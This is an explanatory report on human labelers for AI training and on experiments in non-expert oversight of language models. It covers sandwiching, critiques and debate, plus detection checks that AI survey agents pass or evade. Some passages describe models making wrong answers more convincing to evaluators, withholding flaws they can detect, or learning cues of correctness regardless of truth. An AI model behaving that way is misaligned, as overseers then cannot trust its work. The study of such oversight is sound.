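Training results reveal little about who the labelers were, how they worked or what they thought of the work, but OpenAI surveyed some of them on two projects. Stiennon and colleagues got answers from 21 of the roughly 80 labelers on the 2020 summarization project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports answers from 19 of the roughly 40 InstructGPT labelers. Both surveys were voluntary and anonymous, and Stiennon and colleagues told labelers that the results would not affect hiring or firing.

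### Who the labelers were and what they thought of the job

| | 2020 (21 respondents) | 2022 (19 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties | 74% under 35 |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85% | 89% |

Each respondent counts for about five percentage points, so some of the differences between the two years may be due to chance. In 2022, 53% of respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, though Filipinos, the only Southeast Asian nationality among them, made up only 22%. The form probably caused this mismatch. The published options had no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian labelers may have picked the closest one.

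The InstructGPT labelers also rated five statements about the job. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear and that they were glad to have done the task. Eighteen found it enjoyable and six found it repetitive. Seventeen thought their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral.

The survey's main weakness is that the 19 respondents chose to answer, so they may not represent all 40 labelers. If everyone who didn't respond was unhappy with their pay, only 17 of the 40, or 43%, thought it was fair. The small number of answers is a lesser problem. If four of the 40 had considered their pay unfair, a random sample of 19 would have missed all four only about 7% of the time.

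Labelers also had reasons to answer favorably. Their employer ran the survey and asked about satisfaction alongside nationality, age and gender. The only Uruguayan on a team of 40 might reasonably have doubted that the form was anonymous. What counts as fair pay also depends on what else a person could earn, and the published results do not include anyone's hourly rate.

The survey is therefore weak evidence that the pay was fair. Labelers had more reason to withhold complaints than praise, so the complaints deserve more weight, and nearly a third still called the work repetitive. The answers about instructions also don't measure the quality of the labels. Every respondent found the instructions clear, but the project's screened labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

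### Crowd workers who used chatbots

Workers paid a fixed amount per task earn more by finishing faster, and a chatbot can finish many writing tasks in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how often Mechanical Turk workers used chatbots for such a task. Around June 1, 2023, they paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical research abstracts to about 100 words, and kept 46 of the summaries.

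The researchers trained a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to find the machine-written summaries. Its training data were summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It classified 97–99% of test examples correctly. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. These two cutoffs give the paper's estimate of 33–46%. With margins of error, the range is 20% to 61%.

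Records of what people typed and pasted supported the classifier. Under the stricter cutoff, it flagged none of the summaries from the five people who pasted nothing. It flagged 10 of the 13 summaries with pasted text that had little in common with the abstract and had probably come from a chatbot.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research studies, and again estimated that about a third of summaries were machine-written. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task to see what would reduce that share. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries in each group.

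| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 22% | 24% |
| Use your own words | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| Do not use a chatbot | 24% | 16% | 16% |

Asking people to use their own words made little difference. The direct request and both obstacles lowered the estimate, and combining the request with an obstacle cut it by almost half. Each group had only about 80 people, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

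These measures had drawbacks. Disabling paste also removed one of the best signs that someone had used a chatbot. Among summaries that seemed human-written, those from people who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. The machine-written summaries kept more of these terms than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. That similarity would be a problem for a team that wants to know what people think, though perhaps not for one collecting example answers.

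Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 who almost certainly had, based on signs such as impossibly fast work or text copied from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it.

### How common chatbot use is across many studies

Summarizing medical abstracts is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the rate of one third probably doesn't generalize to other work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured use more directly, by matching the times of people's ChatGPT chats to their records on Prolific. The 408 participants all used ChatGPT at least weekly, and their records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of these submissions, with no detectable increase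 over the period.

The true rate could be higher, because most of the 408 people also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower, because choosing regular ChatGPT users may have raised the estimate. A model decided which chats had helped with a submission, and the researchers compared its decisions with human ones for only 100 submissions. At a rate of 1%, even a small share of false alarms would raise the estimate noticeably.

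The same project shows that workers' own reports can be unreliable. The researchers surveyed another 2,500 people on Prolific. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. The other 1,996 saw lists of statements and reported only how many on each list were true of them, which hid their individual answers. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and from the increase in the average count on those lists, the researchers estimated that 14% had done so.

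About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of the weekly users with matched records had used it on a study at least once. If those users were typical of all weekly users surveyed, at least 43% of the people surveyed had used ChatGPT on a study. Hiding individual answers did little to close the gap between this estimate and the use people reported. Many may therefore have forgotten a single exchange or not thought of it as help.

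People labeling for AI companies may use chatbots more than participants in an average Prolific study. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in studies that took longer and paid better, and comparing two long answers can take ten minutes. They also found that 21 of the 408 people made 64% of the chatbot-assisted submissions. Such heavy users are a particular risk for projects that get most of their data from a few people, as Anthropic did in 2022.

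Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions completed with ChatGPT's help. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 of the assisted submissions on which they had made a payment decision. More than half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, but Prolific's optional chatbot detector checks only open-ended answers. It can't check comparisons either, because a click leaves no text to examine.

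### Which checks still separate people from AI agents

An AI agent can also fill in a whole survey on its own. Survey companies have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. This result is strong evidence against relying on these checks to detect AI, but it doesn't show how often people use agents to do paid surveys.

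A preprint that Prolific funded found little sign of this outside Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were so poor that the lead author, a Prolific employee, blamed old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Attention checks may still help against crude scripts and careless people. Westwood had declined to join the study, citing Prolific's financial interest and outsiders' inability to test its tool.

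Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and tried 12 checks on both AI agents and 211 people who took the survey in person. Without the people, a check that is simply too hard could make a site look full of machines. More than 16% of the people failed some of the checks. Five checks caught many agents and almost no people:

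- software that looks for unusually fast or even typing, very few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting
- a set of questions that AI systems can answer but most people cannot
- a hidden instruction, visible only to software, to choose an unlikely answer
- a hidden instruction to write something unlikely
- reCAPTCHA v3, which looks for signs that software is operating the page

The five checks that worked did not include ordinary attention checks or asking respondents to admit to being AI. The next table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

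| Respondents | Failed at least one |
|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

These counts of AI agents are inexact, because a person who looks up answers or pastes text can also fail. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per site. The Mechanical Turk result is still striking, because Anthropic got most of its 2022 comparisons there. Zhang and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

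The checks were less reliable when a person helped the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas evaded all five in a third of the assisted runs. The researchers also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the checks, and the finished version evaded every check it attempted. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter far fewer people from cheating if the same work paid $20.

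Video attention checks may also help distinguish human respondents from AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites *Mission Possible*, a 2026 study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, which found that 98% of respondents on Prolific passed a video attention check but only 17% of AI agents did. Agents are improving quickly, so such results need regular retesting.

For alignment teams, an agent that impersonates a labeler is probably a smaller risk than a real labeler who quietly asks a chatbot which answer is better. An agent would be hard to pass off as a person on a project like OpenAI's in 2020, where researchers sometimes spoke to labelers by video. Zhang and colleagues warned that their checks might miss people who merely get help. Benchmark questions wouldn't reliably catch them either, because a capable chatbot will usually give the agreed answers. The team would then be paying a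 person for an AI model's answers, and could mistake them for independent evidence about how well AI models judge.

### Kenyan workers and OpenAI's content filter

The best-known reporting on labelers' pay, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023), concerned a different kind of labeling, intended to make ChatGPT less toxic. According to passages reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid workers in Kenia to filter toxic content*, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of pieces of text to Kenya in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. The workers were employees of Sama, a San Francisco company that also labels data for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

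OpenAI confirmed that workers in Kenya had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content. The lowest-paid labelers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) puts the range for all the labelers at $1.32 to $2. Sama presents itself as an "ethical AI" company that has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

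The workers in Kenya tagged harmful text to train a filter to recognize it. They did not compare a model's answers, so their pay does not show what InstructGPT's labelers earned. In a survey of InstructGPT's labelers, 90% of respondents thought their pay was fair, but none of the nationalities reported was Kenyan, so that finding does not apply to the workers in Kenya.

The distinction matters less for the risk of psychological harm, which depends on what people have to read. Labelers who try to provoke a chat assistant into bad behavior also read disturbing text.

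### From a job few researchers wanted to an industry

People who could manage labelers well were hard to find. 80,000 Hours describes data collection as "often considered somewhat less glamorous than research". It lists six useful skills: survey design, data analysis, machine learning, some knowledge of alignment, web development, and a talent for running an organization. Someone with three of these is a stronger candidate than most. 80,000 Hours also suggests joining a labeling team at a machine learning company as a quick route to promotion, because fewer people want those jobs.

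The alignment researcher Beth Barnes had suggested founding an organization to provide labeling for alignment research. Matt Putz and Rudolf Laine tried to start one in 2022 but decided there was not enough demand. Several teams already bought labels from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which may have left too little business for a newcomer that served only alignment research.

More than 900,000 freelancers work through Outlier, Scale AI's platform, whose clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Meta owns 49% of Scale. A newer company, Mercor, hires doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train AI models. It took on about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных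 работников партнерам*, which also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes Mercor as a $10 billion company.

Hiring professionals addresses labelers' lack of expertise, a problem the InstructGPT and WebGPT teams had mostly worked around. A company that has hired lawyers can send them legal questions. Bianet's October 2026 investigation, *Humans in the machine*, describes contractors who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its answers.

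Applicants for these jobs first talk to an AI interviewer. It checks what they say and how they say it, including how fast they talk and how often they say "um". Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. That shows how many people apply, but not whether the interview identifies good labelers. Speaking smoothly has no obvious connection with spotting a flaw in a legal argument. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT at least had candidates do samples of the actual work.

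### Disputes over pay, contracts and monitoring

Better-qualified labelers have also reported poor working conditions. One communications expert told Bianet that her project's client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile, the number of people on the project tripled, and they had to compete for the work. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which draws on reporting by New York Magazine, describes long shifts at Mercor, inexperienced managers and contracts that ended without warning. In late 2025, contractors also accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them another project at a much lower hourly rate.

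Nobody in this reporting measured the quality of the labels, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to journalists. Still, a labeler who loses all pay for a task by running over time has a strong reason to skip a tedious check, much as freelancers in 2019 had reason to pick the longest text without reading it.

Several lawsuits concern whether labelers are really independent contractors, who generally have fewer legal protections than employees in the United States. Mercor faced three class actions over this in the seven months before April 2026, according to Futurism. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes another proposed class action, filed in federal court in California. The suit accuses a recruiter of AI trainers of treating thousands of college students and others as contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and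 methods.

Arguments like this could create a problem for teams that want good labels, because researchers who train labelers, correct their judgments and hold office hours exercise some control over how those labelers work. If courts accept the plaintiffs' case, companies may have to either treat closely managed labelers as employees or supervise them less.

Other lawsuits concern the information that companies collect about labelers. After hackers breached Mercor in 2026, contractors filed at least seven class actions, PYMNTS reported in April. The plaintiffs claim that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also accuse Mercor of monitoring those computers and sharing the data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated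 the breach.

In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people working on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a collective in Paris, found that the recordings could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Noyb also objects to repeated identity checks using documents and video of workers' faces. It wants regulators to fine Scale, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

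Some of this monitoring resembles the methods that best identify AI agents. Zhang and colleagues' most effective check analyzed how people typed, and identity checks make it harder to run many fake accounts. But the researchers recorded typing during a single short survey that people had agreed to take, which doesn't justify recording someone's whole working day. A team could instead limit typing checks to a sample of tasks and tell labelers when it is using them.

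## Experiments on oversight by non-experts

Researcher–labeler agreement is a good measure of label quality only when the researchers can tell which answer is better, as they could with summaries of Reddit posts. Suppose the questions are about surgery and nobody on the team has medical training. Researchers and labelers all pick the more fluent answer, which is correct 70% of the time. They agree on every comparison, yet 30% of the labels are wrong. A surgeon who always picked the correct answer would agree with the researchers only 70% of the time and fall below InstructGPT's 75% cutoff for agreement on rankings.

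Researchers could not detect this problem from agreement rates. They would need someone who knows the right answers but has no part in producing the labels.

### Testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer

Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experiment uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another, so researchers call the design sandwiching. The less capable group supervises the model, using any method except help from the experts, and the experts then judge the result. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes short programs, and engineers would check how well they had done.

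Because the experts know the answers, researchers can count the non-experts' mistakes and measure how much a given kind of help narrows the gap between the two groups. The count includes mistakes that nearly all the non-experts make. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this measure to people who ask an AI system to build software that they cannot fully specify or check.

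Small details of an experiment's setup can affect the result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to review each court case, with or without an AI assistant. The software recorded a requirement as satisfied if they had not finished reviewing it, so running out of time looked the same as approval.

Cotra thought the 2020 summarization project only partly reached the situation these experiments are meant to study. Its model wrote better summaries than the Reddit users who had written the originals, but labelers could still largely evaluate the model's work. For harder tasks, Cotra expected non-experts to need some combination of AI assistance, smaller subproblems, simpler explanations from the model and better training.

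#### Conversations with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of the experiment at Anthropic. They used published answer keys instead of live experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Half of the participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. The other half had five minutes to answer each question from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Every question had four answer options.

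Surge AI recruited five people for each set and paid them at least $20 an hour. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and another 100 alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best automatic prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

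Talking to the model closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and nearly two thirds of it on QuALITY. Participants asked for individual facts before asking for an answer. They also asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story, much as WebGPT's labelers checked quoted sources.

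But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose 18 points. When the researchers combined everyone's answers and weighted them by confidence, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. It was right on only 81% of those, so an overseer who relied on that confidence to approve a model's work would have no warning that about 16 of the answers were wrong.

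The results in the table come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had outscored the model when working alone (84% and 89%). This kept the remaining participants less capable than the model, as the design requires, but it also removed the people whom the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of a more capable system would not see.

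#### How much of the gain came from evaluating the model

A person can score higher with a model's help even if they can't tell when the model is wrong. The simplest strategy is to answer the questions you know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses on the rest will score 57%. If the model is right on 57% of the questions this person doesn't know, accepting its answers raises the score to 76%, close to the 75% that Bowman and colleagues' participants scored.

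This calculation assumes that people can tell when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. On QuALITY, the same strategy would produce about 72%, less than the observed 77%, so checking the story may have helped.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found more direct evidence for the simple strategy. On MMLU, people were less likely to answer correctly if their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, but one would still hope for some sign that extended questioning helped. If people mainly contributed facts that the model lacked, their contribution will shrink as models learn more.

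To make that strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-option questions. Participants knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

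Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. They reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that participants also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, even though the model's original answer was right.

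### Dividing a task into parts that people can judge

Decomposition is another way to help non-experts. Instead of asking someone to judge a large piece of work, a team divides it into parts that are small enough to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this at OpenAI with whole books, which averaged more than 100,000 words in the training data:

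1. Software divided a book into about 200 short passages, and the model summarized each one.
2. The model summarized groups of about 10 to 13 of those summaries, then summarized the results.
3. This continued until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of summarizing summaries.

At each level, labelers wrote summaries or compared two written by the model. They judged a summary only against the text the model had received, so at the higher levels they read other summaries rather than the book. The researchers estimated that labels from people who had read the whole book would each have cost over 50 times as much.

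The researchers tested the final summaries on 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which had been in the training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. These labelers served as the experts, though their only advantage over other labelers was time with the book. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

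Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at individual steps. Labelers who see only the level below cannot notice what earlier summaries left out. If each of four rounds keeps 90% of the important facts, labelers at every step will see a fairly complete summary, but the final one will contain only about 66% of those in the book.

Labelers could not detect some mistakes from a single passage. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. A detail in a mystery may also seem unimportant until the end of the book. More labels on the same passages would not fix these errors, because every labeler would lack the same context.

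Wu and colleagues also addressed two problems left over from the 2020 summarization work. They asked labelers to judge how good a summary was for its length, partly to keep the model from always writing the longest one allowed. They also tested whether to have labelers choose between summaries or write them, an experiment Stiennon and colleagues had considered too expensive. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Labelers could compare summaries three times as fast as they could write them.

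The experiment supports decomposition as a practical way to train a model on work that labelers don't have time to read. It gives less reason to trust the model's finished work, because only people who had read the whole book could measure how much was wrong with it.

### Written critiques and false alarms

With critiques, people still judge the whole answer, but a model points out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to critique summaries that covered one aspect of a text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The model pointed out that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, which the story revealed with the words "Minecraft Steve".

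Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they could see critiques like this, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's critiques. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries with particular flaws in mind, and labelers who saw critiques found those flaws 50% more often. This is a better test of oversight than a search for ordinary mistakes, because the writers had tried to hide the flaws.

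Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to evaluators, and Saunders and colleagues hoped critiques would counteract this. They assumed that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw yourself. This was reasonable for their task because labelers could check a criticism against a passage that was usually short. The 50% figures therefore mainly show that critiques direct people's attention, not that they can replace knowledge a labeler lacks.

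A higher count of flaws can also include false alarms. Saunders and colleagues had their model write a critique even when an answer was perfect. They also trained it to predict whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was valid, so a team could use those predictions to choose which critiques to show.

False alarms matter most when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are seriously wrong, and a critic objects to 8 of them but also to 18 of the 90 sound ones. A labeler who believes every objection will reject 26 answers, 18 of them sound. Someone who can check the objections may correct most of these mistakes, but a person with no medical training may be no better at judging a criticism of surgical advice than at judging the advice itself. Recchia and colleagues' participants also rejected correct answers, though they had no critic.

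Critics can also fail to mention flaws they can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could describe what was wrong. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend toward a smaller gap between the two abilities.

### Why debate helped in some experiments but not others

Debate addresses false alarms by giving another AI system a reason to answer each objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments with human judges have produced mixed results.

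*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews three of the earlier projects. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges without full access to the story more accurate on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges under these conditions, and that selecting for more persuasive debaters improved the results.

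The debates that helped gave judges information they could not get by themselves, because the debaters had read the hidden text. The projects also measured success differently. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments improved a judge's answers, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts were better than one, which is an easier standard to meet.

In the usual form of consultancy, the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert will be right 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger consultants persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow even if debate doesn't improve.

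A harder test, called open consultancy, lets the model argue for the answer it considers best. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

Their Prolific experiment included a small version of debate. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments seemed to help when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

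#### A larger test in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate without a hidden text. The debaters had an advantage over the judges because a capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides, and the judges were people who were not experts in the subjects. The debates covered 100 pairs of claims about ten topics in science and technology. Judges chose one claim from a pair, read a debate with three turns for each side, then chose again. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might at first choose a false claim about US policy toward them.

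Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, a statistically significant increase. Among those who took part in a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results favor debate, but the difference between the two final scores is less certain. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference has a standard error of about eight points.

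The final score for debate was also not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The researchers had balanced each group so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, which probably lowered the scores. The result shows that debate can correct some people who start out wrong, but not that one such judge is reliable enough to approve an AI system's work.

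Combining several judges' answers helped more. When the researchers grouped answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve when people debated the answer with each other after reading the AI debate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Collecting independent votes may therefore be a better use of labelers' time.

Judges' confidence also gave some indication of whether they were correct. Among answers given with at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all answers in that analysis. A team could accept the confident answers and send the rest to experts, but about a quarter of those confident answers would still be wrong.

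Some AI judges did much better than people on the same set of claims. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, a decline that was not statistically significant. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers had not given these AI judges false beliefs beforehand. But if a second model can already answer correctly, a team gains little by adding a less knowledgeable person, unless that person can catch mistakes the models share.

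Stronger systems may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four kinds of oversight. With the same gap in ability between overseer and system, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods worked less well as the system grew stronger.

### Whether careful management is enough

The best case for careful management comes from the summarization projects, where labelers agreed with researchers much more often once OpenAI trained and supervised them closely. Cotra also expected the success of later oversight methods to depend on practical details such as who the judges were, how much practice they had and how researchers worded the questions. If non-experts fail mainly because they rush or misunderstand the task, good management should help on harder questions too.

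Recchia and colleagues' second experiment tests much of this argument. They hired 106 freelancers through Upwork who had completed a short version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher had judged prompt, committed and cooperative. Each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to a question, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and recorded their screens. They earned $17.50 per question, and a later group of 39 could earn another $15 for each correct answer.

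GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and the freelancers finished at 74%. Those who also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research finished at 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of those suggestions were likely to help. Careful selection, generous time and bonuses had therefore brought people to about the model's accuracy, but not above it.

On average, doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have taken support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. If an answer contains several true statements and one bad inference, someone who confirms the true statements may feel they have checked the whole answer. This error would be systematic, so checking the same statements more carefully would not remove it.

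#### Seeing the model's answer first

Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 points, whereas chance alone would have produced about six on 48 questions if everyone had been equally skilled. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%.

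Among the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers but not its research suggestions, the standard deviation was only four points, as one would expect if most of them accepted most of GPT-4's answers. The AI may have helped weak researchers while holding back strong ones, though the result can't establish this because it comes from only ten people who were not randomly assigned. If the AI did have this effect, a simple change could be to have labelers do their own research before they see the model's answer.

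Other evidence supports that order. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and AI systems did worse together if the system presented its answer before the person had tried the problem. One of their own participants found that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". A team could also use questions with expert-checked answers to find people like the two who scored around 90%. Testing for agreement with non-expert researchers might exclude such people.

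#### What management assumes

Coaching labelers requires someone who can recognize their mistakes. The summarization labelers improved partly because researchers could explain why one summary was better than another. When nobody on the team can answer a question, researchers can still correct carelessness and unclear reasoning, but they may pass their own misunderstandings of the subject on to the labelers.

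Even feedback based on the right answers may not help much if each question requires different knowledge. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment saw the answer after every question, yet their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Neither this experiment nor Recchia and colleagues' tested months of coaching on one narrow subject, which might help more but would also make the non-experts more like experts.

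On current evidence, careful management gets people to try hard on the right task, which the 2019 project often failed to do, but it doesn't reliably let them catch a knowledgeable model's errors on subjects they don't understand.

### Whether the copying result rules non-experts out

The opposite argument starts from the 2019 labelers who preferred copied sentences. They could have judged the summaries by reading the post, but many seem to have relied on an easy sign of accuracy. If people take shortcuts when they are able to check, they may rely on them more when checking requires knowledge they don't have. Labelers' tendency to miss errors in assertive text supports this, as does the freelancers' growing confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers.

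This argument assumes that the 2019 labelers did as well as such people can. But they had an incentive to work fast and no instruction against copying, and the closely supervised labelers of 2020 did much better. The copying result is therefore much better evidence that the 2019 working arrangements were poor than that such people can't do the work well.

The Reddit study is also only indirect evidence about oversight by non-experts, because the researchers knew no more about the posts than the labelers did. The labelers lacked a clear standard and enough reason to check, both of which a team can provide, whereas someone who cannot judge surgical advice lacks medical knowledge.

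The argument also depends on people working without help. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants did much better with an unreliable model than without it. Critiques helped labelers find hidden flaws, and debate corrected some mistaken beliefs. None of these methods made non-experts as accurate as experts, but together the results are strong evidence that non-experts can contribute something.

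When people cannot check an answer directly, they judge it by signs such as confidence, detail or a familiar source. A model trained on their choices can learn to produce those signs whether or not the answer is right. Researchers could read the summaries themselves, so they could see that labelers were rewarding copying. To find a similar preference on a subject they don't understand, researchers would need experts to write some questions in which the more convincing answer is wrong, much as Scale AI added questions in which the longest option was wrong.
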